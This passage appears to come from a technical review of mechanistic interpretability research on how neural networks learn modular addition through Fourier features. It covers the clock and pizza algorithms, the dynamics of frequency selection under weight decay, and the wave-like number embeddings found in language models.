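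Take p = 7 and the sum 3 + 6 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. With k = 1, the point for 3 is (−0.90, 0.43) and the point for 6 is (0.62, −0.78). The formulas give a cosine of (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22 and a sine of (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97, which is the point for 2. The scores are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
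| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer already gets the highest score, 1, but the closest wrong answers score 0.62. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5, because a wrong answer near the peak of one wave is near the trough of another.

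The problem is far worse for larger p. With p = 113 and a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.998. A network's confidence depends on the differences between scores, so it would have to multiply these scores by a very large factor to give the right answer a probability near 1. Nanda and colleagues give this as the reason their network combines several frequencies. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99. If the network's five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 places away, would score about 2.6.

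### Inside a trained network

Nanda and colleagues discovered this algorithm by reverse-engineering a trained network. Their transformer takes "a b =" as input and gives its answer at the equals sign. It has 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads and a layer of 512 neurons with the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero.

The algorithm requires products of waves, which a transformer's attention can compute. An attention head takes a weighted average of the vectors for a and b. In this network the weights are themselves waves in a and b, so multiplying them by the vectors gives the products. Two of the heads do this, each mainly at one frequency. The other two have attention patterns that cancel out, and they seem only to make the embeddings larger.

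For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activity. The output weights then combine the neurons along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the neurons' activity is approximately 44.6 times the product of the two cosines minus 43.6 times the product of the two sines. The formula for the cosine of a sum requires these two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are.

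### Does the network need its waves?

The embeddings in this network contain a sixth prominent frequency that the later layers hardly use, so a frequency can be present without contributing much to the network's answers. Nanda and colleagues therefore changed parts of the network and measured the effect on its test loss, the penalty for giving the right answer too little probability on pairs outside the training data.

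| Change | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activity with the fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not.

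The last row of the table is the most important. The rows above it show large percentage improvements, but in a loss that was already almost zero. Those improvements still show that the rest of the network's activity contributes nothing useful to the answers. Together, these tests are strong evidence that this network computes with its waves, and Wang and colleagues also accept such tests as strong evidence.

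The same tests gave the same result for four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each used three or four frequencies, but the frequencies differed between networks. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

### Three phases behind the jump

After identifying the five frequencies that the finished network used, Nanda and colleagues followed them through training with two measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only these five frequencies are kept in the scores, so it falls as the wave solution improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only these five are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

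For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs. Its excluded loss fell along with its training loss, so it didn't yet depend on the five frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network built the wave solution alongside the memorised one. The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, but accuracy on new pairs stayed poor. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the network lost the memorised solution, probably because of weight decay (a steady pull on all weights towards zero). Its test loss dropped only during this last stage.

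The sudden jump therefore comes after a long, gradual change. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated such progress measures. But researchers usually derive the measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't have predicted when the jump would come.

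When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 60 per cent or more of the pairs, the networks generalised without the delay known as grokking and still used the Fourier algorithm.

### Weights written down in advance

If this account is right, we should be able to build a working network without training it. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) does this for a simpler network with one hidden layer and no attention. Each hidden neuron adds one number that depends on a to another that depends on b, then squares the result. For a neuron with frequency k, Gromov sets these two numbers to cos A and cos B, where A = 2πka/p + φ₁ and B = 2πkb/p + φ₂, with random phases φ₁ and φ₂.

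Squaring supplies the product that the algorithm needs:

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A+B) + cos(A−B).

Only cos(A+B) is useful. To select it, Gromov sets the weight from the neuron to answer c to cos(2πkc/p + φ₃), with φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. Multiplying this weight by cos(A+B) gives the term ½ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), in which the phases cancel. This is the score from the Fourier algorithm. The other terms keep a random phase, so they tend to cancel when the network sums over many neurons. With every frequency included, the total has a single spike at the right answer, as in the last column of the p = 7 table.

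Gromov then trained the same kind of network with p = 97 and compared its weights with the formula. The trained weights were periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, as the formula requires. The trained networks contained some noise that the formula lacks, but they reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons, probably because training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random ones do. These networks grokked without weight decay, while those of Nanda and colleagues needed some form of regularisation, so the wave solution doesn't depend on a single training method.

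The formula also works for other tasks that reduce to a sum. For a² + b², one replaces a and b with their squares in the input weights. Gromov had no formula for multiplication, but *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives one, along with a version for sums of many terms. For a³ + ab² + b, Gromov's trained networks never got more than 1 per cent of new examples right.

Gromov's formula uses all the frequencies, whereas the transformer with p = 113 used 5 out of 56. Morwani and colleagues proved a theorem, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), about squaring networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons. If such a network separates the right answer from the wrong ones by the largest possible margin, each neuron has a single frequency and every frequency occurs in at least one neuron. The theorem doesn't establish that ordinary training reaches this margin.

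### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can have the same circles in their embeddings and still add in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of a one-layer transformer with p = 59. One had normal attention and used the algorithm described above, which they call the clock. In the other, they fixed the attention to always give a and b equal weight. This stopped attention from multiplying waves, and the network learned a different method.

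This second method, the pizza, starts from the midpoint between the points for a and b. On a clock face, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and the midpoint of 9 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 10. Both pairs add up to 8 modulo 12, and every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the line through 4 and 10. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. It has to treat the two ends of the line alike, which it can do with absolute values. ReLU neurons can compute these easily, because |x| is the sum of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x).

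The pizza has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The closer a pair is to being opposite, the closer its midpoint is to the centre and the weaker the signal. The score for answer c is

|cos(πk(a−b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p),

while the clock's score is only the second factor. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. They took the score of the right answer for every pair and measured how much it varied among pairs with the same a − b, relative to how much it varied overall. They call this ratio distance irrelevance. A low value means that the score depends mainly on a − b, as in the pizza. The network with fixed attention had a value of 0.17 and the network with normal attention 0.85.

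A second measure compares how the score responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The pizza algorithm uses only their sum, so the responses should be identical. Their similarity was 99 per cent in the fixed-attention network and 33 per cent in the other. Zhong and colleagues also restricted the fixed-attention network's embeddings to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

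Using several circles helps with opposite pairs, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The pizza network got 32.8 per cent of the sums right with a single circle and 99.7 per cent with its three main circles together. The embeddings also contained three partner circles, on which numbers that are opposite on a main circle are close together. These got only 16.7 per cent right on their own, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that they matter little to the final answers.

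In experiments that mixed normal and fixed attention in different proportions, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the share of normal attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share before they switched. Because both algorithms use waves, removing waves from a network can show that it needs them, but finding out how it combines them takes a further measurement.

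### Many neurons, each partly wrong

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains more fully how individual neurons combine to produce a correct answer. They trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo p = 23. In most experiments they trained on all the input pairs because this makes the final weights cleaner, so those experiments show the solution the network learns but don't test generalisation.

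Every neuron had a single frequency, and all 11 possible frequencies occurred. Within each frequency, the neurons' phases were spread evenly around the circle, and all the neurons had similar strengths. Unlike Gromov's network, this one adds the vectors for a and b before they reach the neurons, so both numbers share one phase φ. The output phase was twice the input phase, which is Gromov's condition with φ₁ = φ₂.

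He and colleagues analyse the network with squaring in place of ReLU. Each neuron then contributes the right score, multiplied by cos²(πk(a−b)/p), plus two error terms. This factor resembles the one in the pizza algorithm, so a neuron gives a weak signal when a and b are nearly opposite at its frequency. The errors depend on the neuron's phase and cancel across neurons with different phases, which they call majority voting. For each frequency, three neurons with evenly spaced phases would be enough to cancel the errors.

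The cancellation is incomplete because a and b share a phase. The terms cos 2A and cos 2B in the expansion of the square also remain after the sum over neurons, and they produce false peaks at the answers 2a and 2b. In the example with p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the false peaks are at 6 and at 12 − 7 = 5. Apart from a common factor, the right answer scores 2.5, the two false peaks score 0.75 each, and the other four answers score −1 each. The network still answers correctly as long as its weights are large enough to turn the gap into a confident choice.

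To test whether squaring is a fair substitute for ReLU, He and colleagues trained the network with ReLU and then swapped in other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with |x|, x² or x⁴ but fell to about 4 per cent, the rate for guessing among 23 answers, with x or x³. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 terms cancel because the phases are evenly spread. The network therefore depends on the |x|/2 term, which, like x², has the same value for x and −x.

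### How widely the result holds

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rule, which computes an error signal for each neuron and turns it into changes to the weights. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and learned addition modulo 31. Every rule that led to grokking produced the Fourier algorithm, although the number of neurons involved varied greatly. Standard training with the Adam optimiser used the equivalent of about 154 neurons in the first hidden layer, while training that gave every neuron an error signal of the same size used the equivalent of 254. In both cases, a trigonometric formula fitted to the network's scores classified every held-out pair correctly.

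They found no sign of the pizza algorithm, even though their networks have no attention. This is probably because their networks have separate input weights for a and b. Zhong and colleagues prove that the factor depending on a − b appears whenever a network starts from a sum of waves that treats a and b identically. With separate weights, neurons can have different phases for the two numbers, as in Gromov's formula, and the factor can average out.

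The pattern was less clear in networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training. These networks' embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies, and with light dropout the sum of cosines explained only 71 to 74 per cent of the variance in the scores.

Zhong and colleagues report the largest exception. They trained one-layer transformers with varying widths and shares of normal attention, and only 34 per cent of those that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings. With two to four layers, the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. Their criterion is strict, because each of the first four principal components has to be almost a pure wave, so a network that mixes two frequencies in one component would fail. But some of the embeddings that failed looked like lines or twisted three-dimensional curves, and they left those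 networks to future work. The evidence that networks compute with their waves comes mostly from networks with clean circles and may not apply to the rest.

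## Why does training on modular addition select Fourier modes?

A network can solve modular addition without neurons tuned to single frequencies. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) construct weights that compute every sum correctly without concentrating on a few frequencies. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so any bias toward Fourier modes must come from the table of sums, the training procedure, or both.

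### A shift for every number

Wang and colleagues look for the preference at the start of training, when the weights are still small. Each neuron in their network has an input weight u_a for the first number, an input weight v_b for the second, and an output weight w_c for each possible answer. It computes σ(u_a + v_b), where σ is the activation function, and multiplies the result by w_c. Near zero, the activation function is approximately

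σ(h) = c₁h + ½c₂h².

Substituting this into the gradient splits it into several terms, each containing a particular statistic of the training data, which Wang and colleagues call a probability signature. Some signatures involve two variables, such as the probability of answer c given the first number a. Others involve all three, such as the joint probability of b and c given a.

In the complete table of sums, the two-variable probabilities all equal 1/p, so the terms that depend on them cancel and only the three-variable term remains at leading order. Once a is fixed, b determines c, so this term's statistic is a table with 1/p wherever c = a + b and zeros elsewhere. Apart from the factor 1/p, this table is the matrix for a shift of a places, one of the shifts that make up a circulant matrix. The training data therefore contain one shift for every number, and all these shifts have the Fourier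 modes as eigenvectors. Earlier analyses, including that of He and colleagues, began by writing the weights as waves, whereas this analysis derives the waves from the data.

The surviving term comes from the squared part of the activation function, so networks without a squared part should struggle. This includes purely linear networks and those that use tanh, which has no squared part near zero. In the experiments, tanh networks generalised very poorly and linear networks could hardly fit their training data. Networks with x² or ReLU generalised well with a suitable amount of weight decay, although the expansion doesn't strictly apply to ReLU because it has a corner at zero.

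### How a neuron settles on one frequency

For the first number's weights, the leading-order equation is

du_a/dt = K · [average over b of v_b w_(a+b) − v̄ w̄] − λu_a.

Here v̄ and w̄ are the neuron's average weights, K is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. The weight u_a grows if the neuron's weights for b tend to match its weights for the answers a + b. The equations for v and w have the same form. None of the three equations involves any other neuron, so at this stage each neuron develops independently.

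The equations become much simpler when we write the weights as waves. For each frequency, let û, v̂ and ŵ be complex numbers whose sizes are the amplitudes of the wave in u, v and w, and whose angles are its phases. Then, for every frequency except zero,

dû/dt = C v̂\*ŵ − λû

dv̂/dt = C û\*ŵ − λv̂

dŵ/dt = C ûv̂ − λŵ.

The asterisk reverses the sign of a phase. The five-cycle wave in û grows only through the five-cycle waves in v̂ and ŵ, so the frequencies don't affect one another. The constant C is the same for every frequency.

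Write A, B and G for the three amplitudes, and δ for the phase of û plus the phase of v̂ minus the phase of ŵ. The equations give

dA/dt = C·B·G·cos δ − λA

dδ/dt = −C sin δ · (BG/A + AG/B + AB/G).

The bracket is always positive, so δ moves towards zero. It could also stay at exactly 180°, but that balance is unstable, and training from random weights does not settle there. Training therefore reaches δ = 0, where the output phase is the sum of the two input phases. Gromov built the same condition into his hand-written weights.

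Each amplitude grows in proportion to the product of the other two, so a wave that is already large grows faster. Suppose the phases are aligned, the three amplitudes share the value a, and there is no weight decay. Then da/dt = Ca², and the solution is

a = a₀/(1 − Ca₀t),

where a₀ is the starting value. With C = 1, take one frequency that starts at 0.010 and another that starts at 0.008. By the time the first reaches 1, at t = 99, the second has only reached 0.038. A lead of 25 per cent has become a factor of 26. The formula goes to infinity at t = 100, but a real network leaves the small-weight regime before then, and the equations stop applying.

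He et al. describe this competition as a lottery in which each frequency's ticket is its starting amplitudes and misalignment δ in the neuron. They prove that if all the amplitudes start equal, the frequency with the smallest starting misalignment comes to dominate the neuron. Their network uses the same weights for both numbers, and its equations match the ones above with A = B, apart from constant factors.

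They also found an exact relation between growth and alignment. If the input and output amplitudes start equal, sin δ falls by a factor of R(2R² − 1) by the time the output amplitude has grown by a factor of R. Once the output amplitude has doubled, sin δ is a fourteenth of its original value, so δ is at most about 4°. The phases can therefore align while the weights are still small enough for the approximation to hold.

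To test the approximation, Wang and colleagues compared the leading term with the network's actual gradient and found a cosine similarity of about 0.9. They also trained a small network with p = 7 and 50 neurons, and ran the simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93 per cent of these. There are only three frequencies at p = 7, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The same test at p = 113, with 56 frequencies, would be much harder to pass.

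### What weight decay removes

With weight decay, the equation in the example with equal amplitudes becomes da/dt = Ca² − λa, so a frequency grows only if its amplitude starts above λ/C. If C = 1 and λ = 0.009, the frequency that starts at 0.010 grows and the one that starts at 0.008 fades. When none of a neuron's frequencies starts above the threshold, the neuron shrinks towards zero, as most neurons did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The few that grew were close to pure waves.

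Their main experiment used p = 113 and 2,000 neurons. They trained on 80 per cent of the pairs and replaced the answers to a tenth of these with random numbers.

| Weight decay λ | Correct training examples | Random training examples | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all fitted | all fitted | 0% right |
| 10⁻⁴ | nearly all fitted | nearly all fitted | nearly 100% right |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | fitted | forgotten | most right |
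| 10⁻³ | training fails | training fails | training fails |

These values are for the Adam optimiser. With AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient, similar results needed about 1,000 times as much weight decay.

The third row fits the theory well, because examples with random answers follow no common shift and so don't consistently strengthen the waves. Wang and colleagues found that the growth of the wave-like neurons came almost entirely from the correct examples. In the second row, the network learns the rule and still remembers its random answers, so a network can generalise without discarding everything it memorised.

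The threshold can't explain the first row, where the network trained without weight decay and got every held-out pair wrong. The threshold is then zero, so every neuron can grow waves. The wave equations describe the complete table, but the real training set had gaps and random answers, which produce small accidental correlations between pairs of variables. These correlations act on the weights through the linear part of the activation function, while the wave signal comes from the squared part. The correlations are therefore strongest relative to the wave signal when the weights are small, which may help memorisation start first.

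The same correlations explain why, early in training, the loss falls faster on examples with random answers than on examples with correct answers. Two different sums that share a number, such as 3 + 6 and 3 + 5, never have the same correct answer, but their random answers sometimes coincide. When they do, what the network learns from one example helps with the other.

Once a network has memorised its training data, its predictions are confident and the gradient is tiny. Weight decay continues to shrink every weight in proportion to its size, so only weights that the gradient keeps restoring remain. This is the usual explanation for the delay in grokking. Sager and colleagues measured the leftover weight in trained networks, meaning the size of the weights along directions in which small changes leave the training outputs unchanged. It averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 for the learning rules that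 grokked and between 26 and 135 for those that only memorised. But among networks trained with the same rule, it didn't predict which would generalise.

He and colleagues divide training into three stages, based on a network trained on 75 per cent of the pairs with p = 23. In the first stage, the weights grow quickly, as do all the frequencies in each neuron, though some frequencies grow faster than others. The network fits its training pairs and, because it treats the two numbers alike, also fits the same pairs in reverse order, such as 9 + 4 if it has seen 4 + 9. It fails on pairs it has not seen in either order. In the second stage, the gradient still enlarges each neuron's leading frequency while weight decay prunes the others, and the test loss drops sharply. In the third stage, from about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and slowly corrects the network's answers on the remaining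 held-out pairs.

Nanda and colleagues described a wave solution that grew alongside a memorised one. In He and colleagues' account, the memorised solution already consists of distorted waves, and weight decay removes the distortion. Both accounts could be right for their own networks, which differed in design and in the share of pairs used for training.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation for waves, because Gromov's networks grokked without it.

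### The widest margin

Morwani and colleagues study the solution that training should end at. For one sum, the margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest score of a wrong one. A network's margin is its smallest gap over all the sums, with the total size of its weights held fixed. A theorem by Wei and colleagues implies that, with a very weak penalty on large weights, the solution with the lowest loss has close to the largest possible margin.

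For a neuron that squares its input, the contribution to the average margin is proportional to

the sum over all non-zero k of û(k) · v̂(k) · ŵ(−k).

This is the same three-way product that drives growth in the equations for a single neuron. The sum of the neuron's squared amplitudes is fixed, so splitting it equally between two frequencies divides each amplitude by √2 and each product by 2√2. The two products then add up to only 71 per cent of the product for a single frequency, so the total is largest when the neuron has one frequency. The formula is the same for every frequency, so it doesn't determine which one the neuron learns.

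The network as a whole needs every frequency. To get the widest margin, it has to give all the wrong answers equally low scores, as in the example with p = 7, where each scored −0.5. A pattern of scores that is flat except for a spike at the right answer contains waves of every frequency in equal amounts.

The proof applies to networks with squaring activations trained on the complete addition table. It measures the total size of the weights by adding up the cubes of the neurons' sizes, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up the squares. A neuron's output grows as the cube of its weights, so a few large neurons have the same sum of cubes as many small ones with the same total output. The few large neurons have a smaller sum of squares, so ordinary weight decay favors them. This could be one reason why some trained networks, such as Nanda and colleagues' transformer, use only some of the frequencies.

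In experiments, squaring networks trained with the cubic penalty approached the predicted margin, and almost all of each neuron's power was at a single frequency. In ReLU networks trained with the ordinary penalty, a neuron's main frequency typically accounted for about 90 per cent of the power in its input weights.

He and colleagues partly explain why gradient descent finds this best solution. While the weights are small, reducing the usual loss is almost the same as increasing the average margin. The gradient therefore favours single-frequency neurons from the start of training, long before the network gets close to its final margin.

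### Grokking without a neural network

A preference for waves might still be peculiar to neurons and gradient descent. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, tested this with an algorithm that has neither, the recursive feature machine. It repeats three steps:

1. Fit a kernel machine, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. The best fit has an exact formula, so this takes a single calculation.
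2. Measure how strongly the fitted function responds to small changes in each direction of the input, and average the result over the training examples. This gives a matrix called the average gradient outer product.
3. Use the matrix to stretch the inputs along the directions that matter most, and start again.

With p = 61, the machine used no weight decay and had zero training loss in every round. For about eight rounds, its accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero and its test loss hardly changed. Then its accuracy rose sharply to 100 per cent. Neither weight decay nor a change in training loss can explain this rise.

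The block of the matrix that relates the first number to the second gradually developed stripes, until its entries were constant along each wrapped diagonal or antidiagonal. Mallinar and colleagues found that the block's distance from this form shrank almost linearly from the first rounds. Neural networks trained on the same tasks developed the same stripes.

They then supplied the stripes in advance. They filled the first column of a circulant matrix with random numbers, shifted it to make the other columns, and used the matrix to transform the inputs. With these inputs, an ordinary kernel machine, which can't learn features, solved modular addition and did better than the recursive machine. A neural network trained on 17.5 per cent of the pairs reached perfect accuracy within several hundred passes with the transformed inputs, but hadn't reached it after 3,000 with the original ones.

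A random circulant matrix has the Fourier modes as eigenvectors, but it contains all the frequencies at random strengths. The shift symmetry was therefore enough for generalisation, without selecting a few frequencies. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant matrices carries out the Fourier algorithm exactly. Their proof uses the complete addition table and a separate matrix for each answer. They conjecture that something similar happens in the recursive machine, which uses one matrix and only some of the data.

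### How much of the outcome is forced?

Some learning rules don't produce waves. Sager and colleagues found four that fitted the training data but whose accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero for 15,000 passes through the training data. Two of them send error signals backwards through fixed random weights. Another keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, and the last adds a constant push at right angles to the gradient. Every rule that did generalise produced the Fourier algorithm, so the evidence supports the claim that these networks use waves if they generalise. Even this may not apply to other designs, since many of Zhong and colleagues' transformers reached perfect accuracy without clean circles.

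The number of neurons that carry the waves can also change during training. In the standard setting, the output weights were spread over the equivalent of about 255 of the 256 neurons when the network first fitted its training data. By the time it reached 95 per cent accuracy on new pairs, this had dropped to between 151 and 172. Neurons dropped out if their gradients were small compared with the effect of weight decay.

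Sager and colleagues confirmed this by changing the gradient and weight decay separately. Adjusting only each neuron's weight decay kept nearly all the neurons in use, just as equalising their gradients does. When they equalised the gradients but preserved each neuron's original ratio of gradient to weight decay, the network shrank to the equivalent of about 147 neurons. Wang and colleagues' threshold is similar, but applies to the frequencies within a neuron at the start of training.

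A network's features can also improve while its training loss barely changes. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks with p = 31, using updates whose length doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, a window chosen in advance, each network's training loss varied by less than 8 per cent and it kept getting every training pair right, while its accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to above 90 per cent. A separate linear readout, fitted to the hidden neurons using only training pairs, reached 90 per cent accuracy on new pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did, so the hidden features improved before the output weights did.

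Over the same window, a measure that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan call the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. It is the share of the hidden neurons' variation that depends only on a + b. The final value is low, but even Morwani and colleagues' ideal network scores only 0.4, because its neurons also respond to a − b, 2a and 2b as by-products of squaring. Despite the measure's name, any function of a + b counts, even if it isn't a sine wave, so a neuron that responded to a single answer would qualify. The experiment therefore shows that features of the sum developed at nearly constant loss, but it doesn't show that each neuron came to respond to a single frequency.

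Their theorems establish a similar result only for specially constructed starting weights. They haven't proved that ordinary random weights lead there.

### Why text favours slow waves and addition doesn't

The months and the numbers are both represented by waves because shifting a sine or cosine doesn't change its frequency. The two cases differ in how the data combine the shifts. For the months, the co-occurrence table is a sum of all the shifts, each weighted by the kernel. If the kernel fades smoothly with distance, this sum weakens high-frequency waves more than low-frequency ones.

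The modular addition table has a separate shift for each value of a, and all the shifts have equal weight. A single shift changes a wave's phase but not its amplitude, even at high frequencies.

Renaming the numbers also shows this. Suppose p = 7 and we multiply every number by 5, keeping the remainder after dividing by 7. The sum 3 + 6 = 2 becomes 1 + 2 = 3, which is also correct, as is every other renamed sum. The renamed table is identical to the original, but a wave with one cycle over the old names has a different frequency over the new ones. For a prime p, some multiplier turns any non-zero frequency into any other, so the complete table gives no reason to prefer a slow wave. Renaming the months in a similar way would put January next to June, which would change the co-occurrence table.

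The starting weights also affect the two models differently. In the simplified word2vec model, a small pattern grows at a rate set by its eigenvalue. A pattern that starts at a tenth of the size takes somewhat longer to emerge but reaches the same final strength. Two waves with equal eigenvalues both persist, which is why the months get a matching sine and cosine. In modular addition, a wave's growth rate depends on its own amplitude, and no frequency has a built-in advantage, so small random differences in the starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate a neuron.

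As a result, the months' vectors contain several waves at once, in proportions that the text determines. In an addition network, each neuron usually learns a single wave, and the network has a range of frequencies because different neurons learn different ones. The slowest wave should be the strongest in any two models trained on the same text, but two addition networks trained on the same sums can learn quite different frequencies. This happened in Nanda and colleagues' networks when only the random starting weights changed.

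## Why do number embeddings have periods of 2, 5 and 10?

Numbers in a language model belong to both settings compared so far, text and arithmetic. Their embeddings also contain waves, but some of the evidence for these waves does not depend on modular addition or any pattern of co-occurrence.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 520, which are single tokens in the language model GPT-2-XL. With the numbers in order, each dimension of the embeddings gives a sequence of 521 values. They split each sequence into waves with different periods, where the period is the number of steps in one cycle, and combined the strength of each wave over all the dimensions. The combined strengths had sharp peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with period 10 has the same value for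 all numbers with the same last digit, and a wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones.

The period of 2.5 can come from the same base-10 pattern as the periods of 2, 5 and 10. Any pattern that repeats every ten numbers is the sum of a constant and waves that complete one, two, three, four or five cycles in ten steps. These waves have periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2.

GPT-2-XL also uses these waves when it adds, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports strong waves with periods of 50 and 100 in a Llama model's activations for sums. The embeddings might therefore have peaks because the waves are useful for arithmetic.

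In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues looked for the peaks much more widely, mostly using the numbers from 0 to 999. They found them in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other designs, such as Mamba, and in the word embeddings GloVe and FastText. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues report that different families of models develop equivalent wave-like number embeddings, which are broadly interchangeable. But Fu and colleagues also found the peaks without using a model, in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text.

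### Round numbers

People use round numbers more often than other numbers of similar size. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this for 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus. One reason is that people round numbers, so a speaker might describe an audience of 99 as 100. Another is that people customarily sell things in packs of ten and celebrate 25th and 50th anniversaries.

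Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, counted the number words from 1 to 99 in books in six languages. Frequency fell roughly as 1/n², but some numbers stood above this trend. Divisibility by 10 raised a number's frequency most, followed by divisibility by 5. Divisibility by 3 or 2 had a much smaller effect, and divisibility by 7 had none.

A list of how often each number appears has translation symmetry only if every number is equally common, so any peaks in the list break the symmetry. The peaks are at round numbers such as 10, 20 and 30. Shifting every number up by ten roughly preserves this pattern, but shifting by one moves the peaks to 11, 21 and 31.

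### Replacing every number at random

Fu and colleagues tested whether how often each number appears in the training text is enough to give a trained model its peaks. They replaced every number in the text with a random one, drawing each number with its original probability, so 100 stayed more common than 103. The numbers no longer had any relation to one another or to the words around them. A transformer trained on this text had nearly the same peaks as one trained on the original.

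The theory of word embeddings based on M* instead predicts that, after the replacement, all the numbers would have identical vectors, with no peaks at any period. "Percent" may still appear near numbers unusually often, but the increase would be by the same factor for every number, so their rows in M* would be identical apart from sampling noise.

M* divides out the frequencies, but a language model has to learn them to predict text. In these transformers, a token's embedding also serves as its output weights, so the model scores "100" as the next token by taking the inner product of its embedding with the model's current activation. If the context gives no clue about which number comes next, the model does best by scoring each number by its frequency. It can do this if one direction in the embeddings tracks the logarithm of the frequency, and that direction would contain the peaks. This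 is a likely mechanism, though the replacement experiment doesn't isolate it.

### A peak is not a readable remainder

A direction that tracks frequency would be of little use for arithmetic. It might distinguish 100 from 103, but 103 and 107 would have similar values, and because frequency generally declines as numbers grow, large round numbers would be mixed up with smaller ordinary ones. Fu and colleagues therefore define a second, stricter property, which holds when a linear probe can recover a number's remainder after division by T from its embedding. For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit.

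Their probe computes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries for each possible remainder and chooses the remainder with the highest sum. They fit the weights by logistic regression on some numbers and test them on others to see whether the remainder can be read from the embedding.

The main theorem is that power at the matching periods is necessary but not sufficient for a readable remainder. It is necessary because averaging the embeddings of all numbers with the same remainder mod T cancels every wave that doesn't repeat after T steps. The averages for different remainders can therefore differ only through waves that do repeat after T steps, which have periods T, T/2, T/3 and so on. If Φ_T is the total power of these waves and N is the number of embeddings, the spread of the averages is exactly Φ_T/N. When Φ_T is zero, all the averages are equal, and logistic regression does no better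 than chance.

The paper states this for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. Suppose the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the one-dimensional embeddings −1, 0, 1 and 0. The even and odd numbers have the same average embedding, but a hand-picked rule that labels embeddings below −0.5 even and the rest odd gets three out of four right.

For the second half, the paper builds an example with embeddings on a line. It writes each number as n = mT + r, where r is the remainder, and sets

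e(n) = A·r + B·m.

The first term separates the remainders, and the second spreads out numbers that have the same remainder. With T = 2 and A = 1, the first eight numbers have these positions:

| Number | Remainder r | m | Position with B = 0.1 | Position with B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 11 |
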